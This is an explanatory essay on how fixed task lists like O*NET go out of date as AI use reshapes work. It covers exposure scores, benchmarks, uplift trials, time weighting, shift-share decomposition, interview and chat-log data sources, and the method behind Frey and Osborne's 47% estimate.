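# Why fixed task lists mislead evaluations of AI systems that change the work

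## Tasks, fixed lists, and the ways AI use changes work

Researchers who study what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, or how it will affect jobs, usually start by dividing work into tasks. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as writing a report or reading a scan. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads scans, advises other doctors, trains juniors and helps decide which scan a patient needs. Dividing work this way is useful because a new technology tends to take over or speed up some of an occupation's tasks, and rarely takes over the whole occupation at once. *AI and jobs* (2025), a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that most studies of AI and employment take this approach.

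A fixed task list is a set of tasks, with or without weights for their importance, that somebody records at one date and evaluators keep using later. Most estimates for jobs use the list in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which has nearly 19,000 task statements. The questions in an AI test and the assignments that researchers give people in an experiment are also fixed task lists. All of these lists gradually stop matching the work, because people who have the AI drop some tasks, do more of others and take on new ones.

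### What the different evaluations are for

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, as judged by a stated rule. One such rule counts a task as highly exposed if a language model could do it at least as well as a person in half the time. If six of an occupation's ten equally weighted tasks meet this rule, its exposure is 60%. That figure is not a forecast that 60% of its workers will lose their jobs. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), an International Labour Organization research brief by Rossana Merola and colleagues, treats exposure only as technical susceptibility. This measure leaves out whether firms would find automation profitable, how they would rearrange the work, and how lower costs would affect demand.

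A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. To find out whether this year's model writes better code than last year's, an evaluator has to give both the same problems. A fixed list is therefore the right tool for comparing systems, at least until the benchmark reaches saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate the systems.

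A trial compares work done with AI to a baseline, which is the performance or way of working without it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run such trials with software developers. The usual result is an uplift, the factor by which AI raises output or cuts the time needed. If a job that took three hours takes two with AI, the uplift is 1.5.

A benchmark score measures what a system can do, while a trial measures what changes when people use it. People go wrong when they treat one measurement as the other. Exposure scores are especially easy to misread in this way, because they are based on judgements about capability but readers want to draw conclusions about jobs from them.

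### Old scores and wrong lists

An evaluation can become outdated because the AI improves. For an estimate published in 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning experts which occupations computers could take over. The experts assumed that most creative, social and non-routine cognitive work would stay out of reach, but later scores put writing, analysis and reasoning among the most exposed tasks. The ILO brief reports that Frey and Osborne's scores correlate with wages at −0.56, so lower-paid jobs tended to look more at risk. The scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which rate tasks against language models, correlate with wages at +0.42. Differences in method explain some of this change. The part that comes from better AI can be corrected by scoring the same list of tasks again with a current system.

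The work can also change, and then the list itself is wrong. Merola and colleagues give the example of typewriter mechanics, who cleaned typebars, aligned keys and repaired ribbon mechanisms. These tasks disappeared because offices switched to word processors, not because anyone built a robot to do them. An evaluator in 1975 with perfect knowledge of the coming technology could have correctly marked every task on the mechanic's list as safe from automation and still been wrong about the mechanic's future, and rescoring the same list would not have fixed the mistake.

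People often confuse the two problems because both lead to wrong predictions. One way to tell them apart is to rescore the old list with a current AI system. If the prediction is still wrong, the cause may be the list or something else that exposure scores leave out, such as what the AI costs or whether regulators allow it.

### Four ways in which use changes the work

The changes that matter for an evaluator come in four kinds, here with an invented example of each:

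1. People move time between tasks. An analyst who can draft a report in half an hour writes more reports and makes fewer phone calls.
2. People pick different cases within a task. A radiologist lets the AI clear the plain scans and reads only the doubtful ones.
3. New tasks appear. A paralegal now checks whether the court cases in an AI draft exist.
4. The order of the steps changes, or the standard of a good result. A designer brings five finished mock-ups to the first meeting, where a rough sketch used to be enough.

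These changes make a fixed task list inaccurate in different ways. When time shifts between tasks, every item on the list is still real and only the weights are wrong. A new task is missing from the list, but an evaluator can find it by asking people what they do all day. A change in the order or standard of the work is harder to deal with, because the old boundaries between tasks may no longer make sense. A change in the cases people handle is probably the hardest to notice. "Reads scans" is still on the radiologist's list and may still take up the same number of hours, but the average scan is now much more difficult. A trial that used last year's mix of scans would measure the AI's help on scans the radiologist no longer reads.

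The same task name can cover quite different ways of working. In *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, Crowston and Bolici used press articles about machine learning to identify three patterns of use: decision support, blended decision making and complete automation. "Approve a loan application" could appear on a task list under all three, although the loan officer's work would be different under each.

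In software development, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found evidence that AI use has so far shifted time from project management and coordination to core technical work, which is the first kind of change. They also found that traditional companies often reorganise very little, even when individual workers become more productive. A task list can therefore go out of date at very different speeds. Open-source programmers, who choose what to work on, can make a list obsolete quickly. In a firm with settled job descriptions, the same list might stay accurate for years, so an evaluator there has less to worry about.

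Older technologies provide examples of the other kinds. When hospitals replaced paper charts with electronic records, complaints followed. *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) lists several: more time on data entry, screens that did not match the order in which clinicians work, and interrupted conversations with patients. A task list from the paper era would have included keeping records, but not the doctor typing while the patient talks.

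### Which way the error runs

A fixed task list can make AI look better or worse than it is, so evaluators cannot correct for it by always adjusting in one direction. Merola and colleagues point out that an exposure score can overstate the threat to a job by counting tasks that will soon vanish in a reorganisation. A score can also understate the threat, as with the typewriter mechanic or a task that looks hard to automate until a firm rearranges the steps around it.

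The same thing happens with uplift. In an invented example, an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them drafting five reports, at two hours each. The other 30 hours go to work that AI does not help with. An AI system then makes drafting five times as fast. The old tasks, meaning the mix of work from before the AI, now take 2 + 30 = 32 hours, so the uplift is 40/32 = 1.25.

But suppose the analyst keeps drafting for 10 hours a week and writes 25 reports. This is task substitution, the movement of time towards tasks that AI has made faster. Without AI the new mix would take 50 + 30 = 80 hours, so the uplift on the new mix is 80/40 = 2. Both sums are correct. The figure of 1.25 leaves out the value of the 20 extra reports. The figure of 2 counts each of them as worth two hours of an analyst's time, though nobody thought they were worth that when they took two hours each to write.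 The benefit to the analyst's employer probably lies between the two figures.

The AI may also create a new task, such as checking its drafts. If each draft needs an hour of checking, the original five reports take 2 hours to draft and 5 to check, the week comes to 37 hours, and the uplift on the old output drops from 1.25 to about 1.08. With two hours of checking per report, the week comes to 42 hours, and the analyst would have been quicker without the AI. An evaluator who timed only the drafting would still report a fivefold gain. Leaving out the extra reports understates the AI's usefulness and leaving out the checking overstates it, so evaluators have to observe what the analyst now does to know which omission is larger.

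The evidence on the size of the overstatement is weak. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put productivity gains at 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally lower again in natural experiments, where researchers observe an introduction of AI that they did not arrange. They interpret the decline as a sign that AI is difficult to fit into real workplaces. The decline could occur because tidy assignments leave out checking and other new work, but it could also occur because the experiments differ in their participants and tools, or because over 70% of the experimental studies concern simple, well-defined tasks.

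For jobs, as opposed to productivity, the history of automation is a reason to suspect that people are too alarmed. The economist David Autor argues that journalists and even experts tend to overstate how much machines replace people and overlook how much they make the remaining human work more valuable. His argument is about commentary on past automation, and it does not settle whether an exposure score for a particular occupation today will be too high or too low.

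### Where the idea comes from

Other tools also change the work they are built for. John Carroll, Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson, who studied how people use computers, described a task-artifact cycle in 1991. Designers look at a task and build a tool for it. The tool makes some things easy and others difficult or impossible, so people change what they do. Their new way of working creates new requirements, the designers build another tool, and the cycle starts again. For example, people who used to work out one version of a budget by hand began to work out dozens with spreadsheets. In a passage that Grimm quotes in *John M Carroll on tools*, Carroll went further, claiming that a new tool also changes the setting of the work and even people's reasons for wanting to do it at all. On this account, a task list describes one moment in the cycle, and a good tool will make the list out of date.

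Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, came to a similar view through work on aircraft cockpits. Their field's own fixed list dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people do better with what machines do better, so that designers could assign each function to whichever did it better. The approach was later called MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts. A modern exposure score has much the same form, with a language model as the machine.

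The objection to fixed task lists is that replacing a human step with a machine step changes the steps around it. In a 1997 position paper, which *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) summarises, David Woods called the assumption that those steps stay the same the "substitution myth". Activities depend on one another, so a larger role for the machine changes what the person has to do to cooperate with it. Researchers who watched operators found that automation gave them new mental work, often at the worst times, and new things to know, although developers had expected it to reduce their work. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) concluded that dividing functions by "who does what" cannot succeed, because automation "transforms human practice" and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They argued that designers should ask how to make people and machines work together.

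Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings called it an "automation surprise" when the autopilot does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, drew on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. The automation flew the aircraft, and pilots became managers of the automation and handlers of its anomalies. A typical question from a pilot was "What is it doing now?" A list of piloting tasks written before these systems existed would not have included working out which mode the autopilot had put itself into. Crews also chose when to use the automation. Many of their tricks of the trade were ways to avoid parts of it, some of them only in difficult situations. Dealing with the system became more demanding when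 the flight was going badly, so an average over a whole flight would hide the increase.

This evidence is mostly qualitative, and much of it concerns systems that their critics thought badly designed. Woods and Sarter credit cockpit automation with economic and safety benefits, and they describe the accidents as rare. The evidence firmly establishes that the pilot's job changed, but it is much weaker on how much time pilots spent on each task. The Fitts list still has defenders, who think it captures the main regularity in automation well enough. They may be right about choosing which functions to automate, since a designer can learn from such a list what a machine could take over. But the designer learns little from it about what the person will be doing afterwards.

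That leaves the evaluator in an odd position, having to study work that does not exist yet. Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem in 2000. Studies of present practice are supposed to guide the design of a technology, yet the technology will change the practice, what counts as expertise in it and how it fails. Miller and Feigh set out the four difficulties that Woods and Dekker saw:

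- plurality: there are several versions of how a change will affect the work, so there is no single future task list to score;
- underspecification: each version is vague about much of what people would be doing in it;
- lack of grounding: a version can lose touch with, or even contradict, what research has found about the effects of such changes;
- overconfidence: advocates believe that the consequences they predict, and only those, will follow.

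Holloway's newsletter *Good Work—Edition Nº 10* applied this criticism to the best-known number in the field, Frey and Osborne's estimate that up to 47% of US employment was at risk from computers. A two-digit percentage does look too precise for something so underspecified.

Miller and Feigh offer a partial answer by distinguishing two paths. On the technology-driven path, engineers build the tool first and discover the new work afterwards. On the work-driven path, they first try to describe the future work. The technology-driven path has produced electronic flight strips that air traffic controllers rejected and electronic checklists that few astronauts adopted. Miller and Feigh also blame it for an automated air traffic control system that took 14 years, cost $5 billion and never went into service, though projects of that size usually have several problems.

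On the work-driven path, the analyst looks for constraints because, unlike tasks, they often do not depend heavily on the tools people have. Miller and Feigh's example is a crew on Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach Earth, and no decision aid will shorten that delay, so the crew will do whatever tasks it ends up with without a live conversation with the ground. Miller and Feigh claim only that today's constraints will "more often than not" persist, and their case study concerns spaceflight, where physics imposes unusually firm constraints. An office has fewer firm constraints, but it does have some, such as a legal duty for a named person to sign the accounts. An evaluator who records them beside the tasks will still have a basis for the evaluation when the tasks change.

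## Drawing up a list of tasks and keeping it current

Few evaluators write their own list of tasks. Most download O\*NET, which covers nearly every US occupation and makes their results comparable with other people's. They therefore accept its staff's decisions about which tasks to list, how to rate them and how often to repeat the surveys.

### How an entry gets into O\*NET, and how old it is

Version 30.2 of O\*NET pairs 923 occupations with 18,796 tasks, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a paper that builds an exposure index on the database. That is an average of about 20 tasks per occupation. O\*NET's official *Task Statements* file lists each task's wording, date, source and number of respondents. For example, one task of survey researchers begins "Conduct surveys and collect data" and is dated August 2025, with 26 respondents and "Occupational Expert" as the source.

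For most occupations, the respondents are people who do the job, but experts answer instead when an occupation is small and its workers are hard to reach. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, put the usual sample at 20 to 40 workers per occupation. Samples of this size are adequate for rating a task that nearly everyone in the job does, but too small to reliably detect one that has only begun to spread. If one paralegal in twenty checks AI drafts, a sample of 30 will contain one or two who do.

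O\*NET's staff update the ratings in rotation. In the years that Freeman and colleagues studied, each annual release updated roughly 100 occupations and kept the older ratings for the other 800. At that rate a full round takes nine years, and a typical entry is four or five years old. The intervals were also irregular, which raises the average age. By 2019 O\*NET had rated most occupations twice, some only once and others three times.

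The Labor Department updates O\*NET every quarter but leaves most entries unchanged, so a recent version number is a poor guide to an entry's age. The total number of statements is also a poor guide, since its rise from 18,796 in one release to 18,797 in a later one could mean that staff added one task or replaced several hundred. The date beside each entry is more useful. An entry dated before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, cannot include any task that people took on because of chat models.

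### Weighting the tasks

An evaluator who combines 20 task scores into one figure for an occupation has to decide how much each task counts. O\*NET has several ratings that can serve as weights. Workers say whether a task is relevant to their job, rate its importance from 1 to 5, and report how often they do it, in seven bands from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". O\*NET classifies a task as "core" if at least 67% of workers find it relevant and its average importance is 3 or higher, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

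Researchers disagree on which of these to use. Eloundou and colleagues, whose exposure scores are the best known, gave core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions people write for AI agents, uses the importance ratings. It leaves out 846 of the 18,797 statements because they have no valid rating.

None of these ratings measures time. Barbers give high importance both to sterilising their instruments and to cutting hair, but they surely spend far more of the day cutting hair. Frequency does not solve the problem either, since answering a phone call and analysing a dataset can both happen once a day. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, tried to estimate the missing quantity for nearly 18,000 tasks. They define the daily time on a task as

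time on task = (times per day) × (hours each time).

A task that somebody does twice a day for 90 minutes takes 3 hours, or 43% of a seven-hour day. The estimate goes through four steps:

1. Convert O\*NET's frequency bands into times per day. "Hourly or more" becomes 7, "several times daily" becomes 2, and "daily" becomes 1.
2. Show a language model every pair of tasks in an occupation and ask which one takes longer on a single occasion. Discard the pairs on which it is unsure, and combine the rest into a ranking.
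3. Find hours for each task that respect the ranking and add up to seven hours a day.
4. Where several solutions fit, take the one with the widest gap between the longest and the shortest task.

The seven hours leave one hour of a normal day for breaks, commuting and tasks that O\*NET does not list. For 64% of occupations, no solution satisfied the whole ranking, so the researchers dropped parts of it, starting with the shortest tasks.

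Weighting tasks by estimated hours makes a large difference to exposure for some occupations. The table shows the share of each occupation that counts as exposed to language models, first with core and supplemental weights and then with the hours.

| Occupation | Core/supplemental weights | Time weights |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
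| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |

Massage therapists have many exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, that take little of their day, while actuaries spend most of theirs on a few exposed tasks, such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums. Weighting tasks by the time they take lowers the measured exposure of most jobs and raises it for the most exposed. It also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, and the newcomers include economists, statisticians and computer programmers.

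An occupation can leave the top 25 without becoming less exposed. Bookkeeping clerks leave it although their exposure goes up, because other occupations rise further. Telemarketers leave it with 86% of their time exposed. A government would be making a mistake if it dropped the clerks from its retraining plans because they are not on the new list.

The hours are also estimated indirectly, since nobody timed anyone at work. To check the rankings, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 52 workers in five occupations to compare tasks by length. The workers' combined rankings agreed moderately with the estimated ones (correlations of 0.50 to 0.66), about as well as a typical worker agreed with the group. Other sets of hours also satisfy the constraints, and the most different set the researchers found differed from the published one by about 1.5 hours on average, a fifth of the day. Errors of this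 size seem unlikely to overturn the results for massage therapists and actuaries, but they could erase a five-point difference between two clerical jobs.

Time weights also go out of date, partly because of AI use. The frequencies come from the same rotating survey as the rest of O\*NET, so they mostly describe work before AI. The calculation also assumes that frequency and duration are independent, which is not true when task substitution occurs. The analyst, for example, wrote more reports once drafting was faster. Somebody therefore has to collect new frequencies before recalculating the hours.

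### How fast work changes inside occupations

How quickly a task list goes out of date depends on how work changes. An old list with new employment figures is enough if people mostly move from one occupation to another, but somebody has to revise the list if the occupations themselves change. Economists separate these two kinds of change with a shift-share decomposition.

Let W be an occupation's share of employment and A the share of its working time that is routine. W₀ and A₀ are the values at the start, and Δ means the change over the period. Summing over all occupations, the change in routine work is

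Σ W₀ΔA + Σ A₀ΔW + Σ ΔAΔW.

The terms measure, in order, change within occupations, change from people moving between occupations, and an interaction between the two. Suppose there are only two occupations. The first shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 of employment, and the second grows from 0.5 to 0.6. The share of time spent on routine work falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in the first and from 0.2 to 0.1 in the second. The overall share then falls from 0.40 to 0.22, and this drop of 0.18 splits as follows:

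| | First occupation | Second occupation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within (W₀ΔA) | 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.10 | 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Between (A₀ΔW) | 0.6 × −0.1 = −0.06 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Interaction (ΔAΔW) | −0.2 × −0.1 = 0.02 | −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01 | 0.01 |

The interaction term is hard to interpret, so many researchers avoid it by using the average of the starting and final values as weights. The within part is then 0.45 × −0.2 + 0.55 × −0.1 = −0.145, the between part is −0.035, and they add up to −0.18. By either method, at least 80% of the fall comes from change within occupations. An evaluator who updated the employment figures but kept the old task data would put routine work at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 and report a fall of 0.04 instead of the actual 0.18.

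Freeman and colleagues applied the version with the interaction term to 170 job characteristics in O\*NET, comparing ratings from around 2005 with ratings from around 2015 in 371 occupations. These characteristics are broader than tasks and include how automated the job is, how often people work in teams and how much they need to know about computers. Change within occupations was larger than change between them for 222 of the 244 survey questions, partly because the mix of occupations hardly changed in those ten years. For example, the share of workers who rated teamwork highly rose by 5.6 percentage points, of which 5.3 came from change within occupations.

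*The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern over a longer period. It counts words that refer to different kinds of task in 7.8 million job advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Between 1950 and 2000, words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per 1,000 words, while words for non-routine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5. About 88% of the overall change in task content happened within job titles. Advertisements describe the workers employers hope to find, which may differ from the work those people end up doing, and three big-city newspapers cover only part of the country. Still, worker surveys have quite different faults, and they also show that most of the change happened within occupations.

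Freeman and colleagues call most of the changes they found modest. At the pace they measured for teamwork, an entry four or five years old would be off by two or three percentage points, and few evaluations are precise enough for that to matter. But their data end in 2015, and Atalay and colleagues' data end in 2000. A nine-year rotation is too slow if people reorganise their work around language models in two or three years; otherwise, O\*NET will stay usable for much longer than its critics expect.

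### When new wording looks like new work

Comparing an old task list with a new one can give a badly wrong picture of how work has changed. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, compared the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the US government's earlier catalogue of jobs, with the 2018 release of O\*NET. They extracted 114,873 task entries from the older source and 20,024 from the newer one. Much of the difference between the lists comes from how the two sources describe jobs, so counting every 1977 task without an identical match in 2018 as lost would lead to the false conclusion that most American work had disappeared.

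Even trivial differences in text add up. When the researchers removed capital letters, punctuation, common words and word endings, and then merged the statements that had become identical, the number of distinct statements fell from 134,897 to 98,937. Some of these were the same task in several occupations. Many further cases needed somebody, or a language model, to read them for meaning. They fell into four groups:

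- The same activity in other words. "Counts bananas" in 1977 matches "Counts or weighs and bundles items" in 2018, although a standard measure of text similarity rates the two as only weakly related.
- A merger, where a broad new statement absorbs a detailed old one. A 1977 entry about reading work orders for tube tolerances and inspection coils became part of a general entry about reading work orders.
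- A split. Installing custom equipment on cars became two tasks, one for agreeing the changes with the customer and one for installing the equipment.
- A real addition or removal, such as taking a test skein off a tube and hanging it on a board for each furnace, which has no counterpart in 2018.

Only the last group is evidence that the work changed. The sorting also contains errors, because the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, to classify statements too numerous to check by hand. Whoever revises a list can spare later users most of this trouble by taking a few minutes to record which of the four kinds each edit was, so that finding out nearly fifty years later doesn't require a research project.

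A comparison of texts will also miss work that changes while the words stay the same, like the radiologist's scans.

### Tasks the list never had

A task can be missing from a list because it is new or because nobody ever wrote it down. In the working paper *TaskNet* (November 2026), Wang, Haupt and colleagues built new task lists for six occupations from interviews with workers. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), 132 workers gave 2,726 reports of things they do, which the researchers condensed into 202 task statements. Another 318 workers then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

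Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. In these six occupations, TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks reported by workers whose interviews the researchers had not used to build it, while O\*NET covered 79%. When the researchers recalculated exposure to AI with the longer lists, some estimates went up and others went down.

The gap of ten points probably overstates how much better the new list is. TaskNet has 202 statements where O\*NET has 118 for the same occupations, and a longer list has more chances to match whatever a worker mentions. TaskNet had almost no advantage in matching the activities in employers' job postings, at 72.5% to 70.2%. Interviews also miss things. A quarter of O\*NET's entries for these occupations had no match in TaskNet, either because the tasks are no longer done or because nobody thought to mention them.

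Analysts at the National Center for O\*NET Development, which maintains the database, accepted all 202 statements. Acceptance in the study does not mean the statements are now in the public database, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. The check was also not fully independent, since Phil Lewis, who works at the centre, is an author of the study. The centre has a wider interest in the subject, and Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) wrote a review for it, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, of possible ways to add a measure of AI's impact to the database.

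The 79 missing tasks are probably a poor measure of how much AI has changed these jobs. EconoTimes cites a research post by the company Mercor that attributes the creation or reshaping of only five tasks to AI, including designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated material in legal work. If that count is roughly right, most of the tasks missing from O\*NET were ordinary work, and an evaluator in 2019 would have found much the same gap. In that case, a list can be seriously incomplete on the day it appears, and its age is not the only warning sign.

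Some new work consists of whole roles rather than single tasks. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) studies novel occupational roles, using US census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey data from 2011 to 2023. Younger and better-educated workers are more likely to hold these roles, even within the same detailed occupation and industry. The roles pay more than established work, and the premium lasts beyond the first years in the job, though it is smaller for older kinds of new work, after the expertise has spread. The paper also traces new roles to surges in demand at particular times and places.

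These findings suggest that a task list that is updated slowly will miss well-paid work in particular, and so understate what people gain when technology changes their jobs. The findings do not necessarily apply to every new task. A paralegal who checks AI citations has a new duty but not necessarily a scarce skill, and may earn nothing extra. The findings also suggest looking for missing tasks among recent entrants and in places where demand has jumped, but a sample of 30 typical workers in an occupation may include very few of those people.

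### Interviews, surveys and chat logs

Interviews are good at finding missing tasks because workers are not choosing from somebody else's list, but they are hard to extend to many occupations. TaskNet used 22 interviews per occupation. At that rate, covering all 923 occupations would take about 20,000 interviews, plus the work of rating the results. TaskNet also covered only six occupations, so it is unclear whether others would show the same gap.

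A representative survey covers the whole workforce, including people who don't use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that ran in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents gave their occupation, saw the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for it, and said which ones they regularly do and which of those they use generative AI for. This gives an adoption rate for each activity. People use generative AI in many occupations and for many activities, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do.

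This method can correct the weights on a list, because it shows which activities people still do and how that differs between waves, but it cannot find tasks missing from the list. A respondent who spends every morning checking AI output cannot report that work unless O\*NET already lists it. The survey also measures whether people use AI for an activity, not how many hours the activity takes.

Chat logs record actual use, and they are available in enormous numbers. The Anthropic Economic Index takes anonymised conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and assigns each one to the O\*NET task whose description is closest in meaning. Anthropic published five rounds of data covering December 2024 to February 2026. *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), sorted 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations into O\*NET's work activities, which are broader than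 tasks and shared between occupations. It distinguished activities that the AI assisted from those it performed.

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and found that the correlation between any two of the four measures was below 0.4. They think the disagreement comes largely from how the chats are sorted into tasks. An O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job, but the software that sorts the chats usually has no information about the user's job, so it tends to assign a generic label. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were labeled "Edit written materials or documents", a task found in occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do it as part of something else, such as preparing a report or a legal brief. In the chat data, the ten largest tasks account for 46–61% of all AI use, compared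 with 22% in the survey.

The logs can also miss new tasks that should be added to the list. When the software assigns every conversation to the nearest existing task, it records new tasks as old ones. Someone who asks Claude to test another AI system's answers, for example, may be counted as doing quality control or editing. Rare tasks can also be left out. Peter McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff's measure for Anthropic requires at least 100 observations of a task, about 0.0025% of the traffic, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* explains. The threshold protects privacy and reliability, but a new task will often fall below it in its first months.

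Researchers may find new tasks in logs of AI conversations if they sort the conversations without forcing them into the old list, or compare them with the user's occupation. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of these become a regular part of how they work with it. A survey that shows respondents only their own occupation's activities would miss this. But logs contain only the work that people bring to the AI, so they would miss the two hours that an accountant saves on spreadsheets and spends with clients instead.

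A platform's users are also an unrepresentative sample of workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of Claude's consumer conversations and 52% of those from its business customers. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of the workforce but account for 0.7% of conversations. A usage score therefore reflects who has signed up as well as what AI can do in a job.

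Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters for a typical study of AI and employment. They built ten versions of the same exposure score, keeping the task ratings fixed and changing only the source of the usage data. Then they used survey records for 2015 to 2024 to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after the arrival of ChatGPT. Higher exposure went with lower employment when they used data from Claude's consumer service. The estimate changed sign when they used data from its business service, in every release that allowed the comparison, even though the company, model family and sorting method were the same. The estimate also varied with the date of the consumer data. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest data and 0.22 in the latest.

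Reweighting the users to match the workforce removes part of the problem. It shrank the estimate by 93% for the Anthropic-based score, leaving an effect indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. But reweighting corrects only for the mix of occupations on the platform. Nurses who use Claude may use it for tasks quite different from those that fill most nurses' days, and no representative data yet link hours and AI use to O\*NET tasks. An evaluator who finds an effect with one platform's data should at least repeat the calculation with another's before believing it.

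Other sources combine some of these strengths. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Requirements Survey collects short descriptions of critical tasks from a representative sample of jobs. *Classifying Job Tasks Using a Sentence-Transformer Model* (Nestoriak and Oh) describes a way to match these descriptions to O\*NET by meaning. Since the descriptions do not start from O\*NET's list, the ones that match poorly may be tasks missing from that list. *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) extracts O\*NET's categories from online job postings, which appear continuously but have the same drawback as the newspaper advertisements.

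It makes sense to use interviews and open descriptions to find new tasks, a representative survey to weight them, and chat logs to see early where AI use is growing. The job is much smaller for a single firm or occupation, where an evaluator can ask ten or twenty workers what they did last week and count how many of their answers are on the list. This is a small version of the TaskNet check. A list that covers nine in ten answers is probably good enough, but if it covers only six in ten, better scoring will not make up for the missing tasks. It also helps to ask how long each task took, because the count gives every answer equal weight.

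### Freezing a list and replacing it

There is a good case against revising the list as often as possible, because revisions make changes in exposure harder to interpret. Suppose an occupation's exposure was 40% in 2024 and is 48% in 2026, but the list changed in between. The rise could come from better AI, from different work, or from an editor who split one exposed task into three. If the list, scoring rule and weights had all stayed the same, the rise could only have come from changes in the AI. Frequent revision also makes results harder to reproduce and gives researchers more chances to choose, perhaps without noticing, the list that suits their argument.

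Dated versions with an overlap period meet both needs. The evaluator freezes and dates each version of the list. When a new version replaces an old one, the evaluator scores both with the same AI system. In the invented example, suppose the 2026 system gives 55% on the old list and 48% on the new one. AI exposure rose by 15 points on the old work, and changing the list lowered the result by 7 points. The headline rise of 8 points combines these two changes and doesn't show either separately. Statistical offices link old and new baskets of goods in a similar way in a chained price index.

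O\*NET supplies half of what this requires, since its releases are numbered and its entries are dated. Evaluators have to create the overlap themselves by scoring two releases side by side. They should change the weights in a separate step, because new weights alone can greatly change an occupation's result, as they did for actuaries. A record of which statements were reworded, merged, split, added or removed shows whether the 7-point difference came from changes in the work or from edits to the list.

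Scoring both lists on one date is enough to calculate an adjustment, but a second date is worth adding. The new tasks on a list often include checking or directing the AI, and later systems may be able to do some of that too. The difference between the lists would then shrink, and an adjustment calculated once in 2026 would be wrong by 2028. The extra scoring is cheap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $250 for a language model to compare tasks in 876 occupations. Finding out what people in those occupations now do costs much more, and evaluators are most tempted to skip this step.

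## Scoring tasks for exposure to AI, and how past scores turned out

After listing tasks, evaluators have to decide which ones AI can do. The three best-known attempts for the United States produced the figures 47%, 9% and 80%. These figures measure different things, though people often quote them as rival estimates of the same quantity. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that computers could probably take over completely. The 9% is the share of individual jobs that computers could probably take over completely. The 80% is the share of workers who could do at least a tenth of their tasks much faster with a language model.

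### From 70 labels to 47% of US jobs

Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, break their method into four stages:

1. At a workshop in Oxford in early 2013, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming that plenty of data was available, and a 0 if not. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1.
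2. Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET ratings to stand for three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation (such as finger dexterity), creative intelligence (such as originality) and social intelligence (such as negotiation). They then trained a classifier, a statistical model that predicts the label from the nine ratings.
3. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations that had ratings, which gave each one a probability of automation.
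4. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk. With employment figures for 2010, that came to 47% of US workers.

The experts used the task list only at the first stage, when they looked over the O\*NET descriptions. The other 632 occupations got their scores from nine general ratings.

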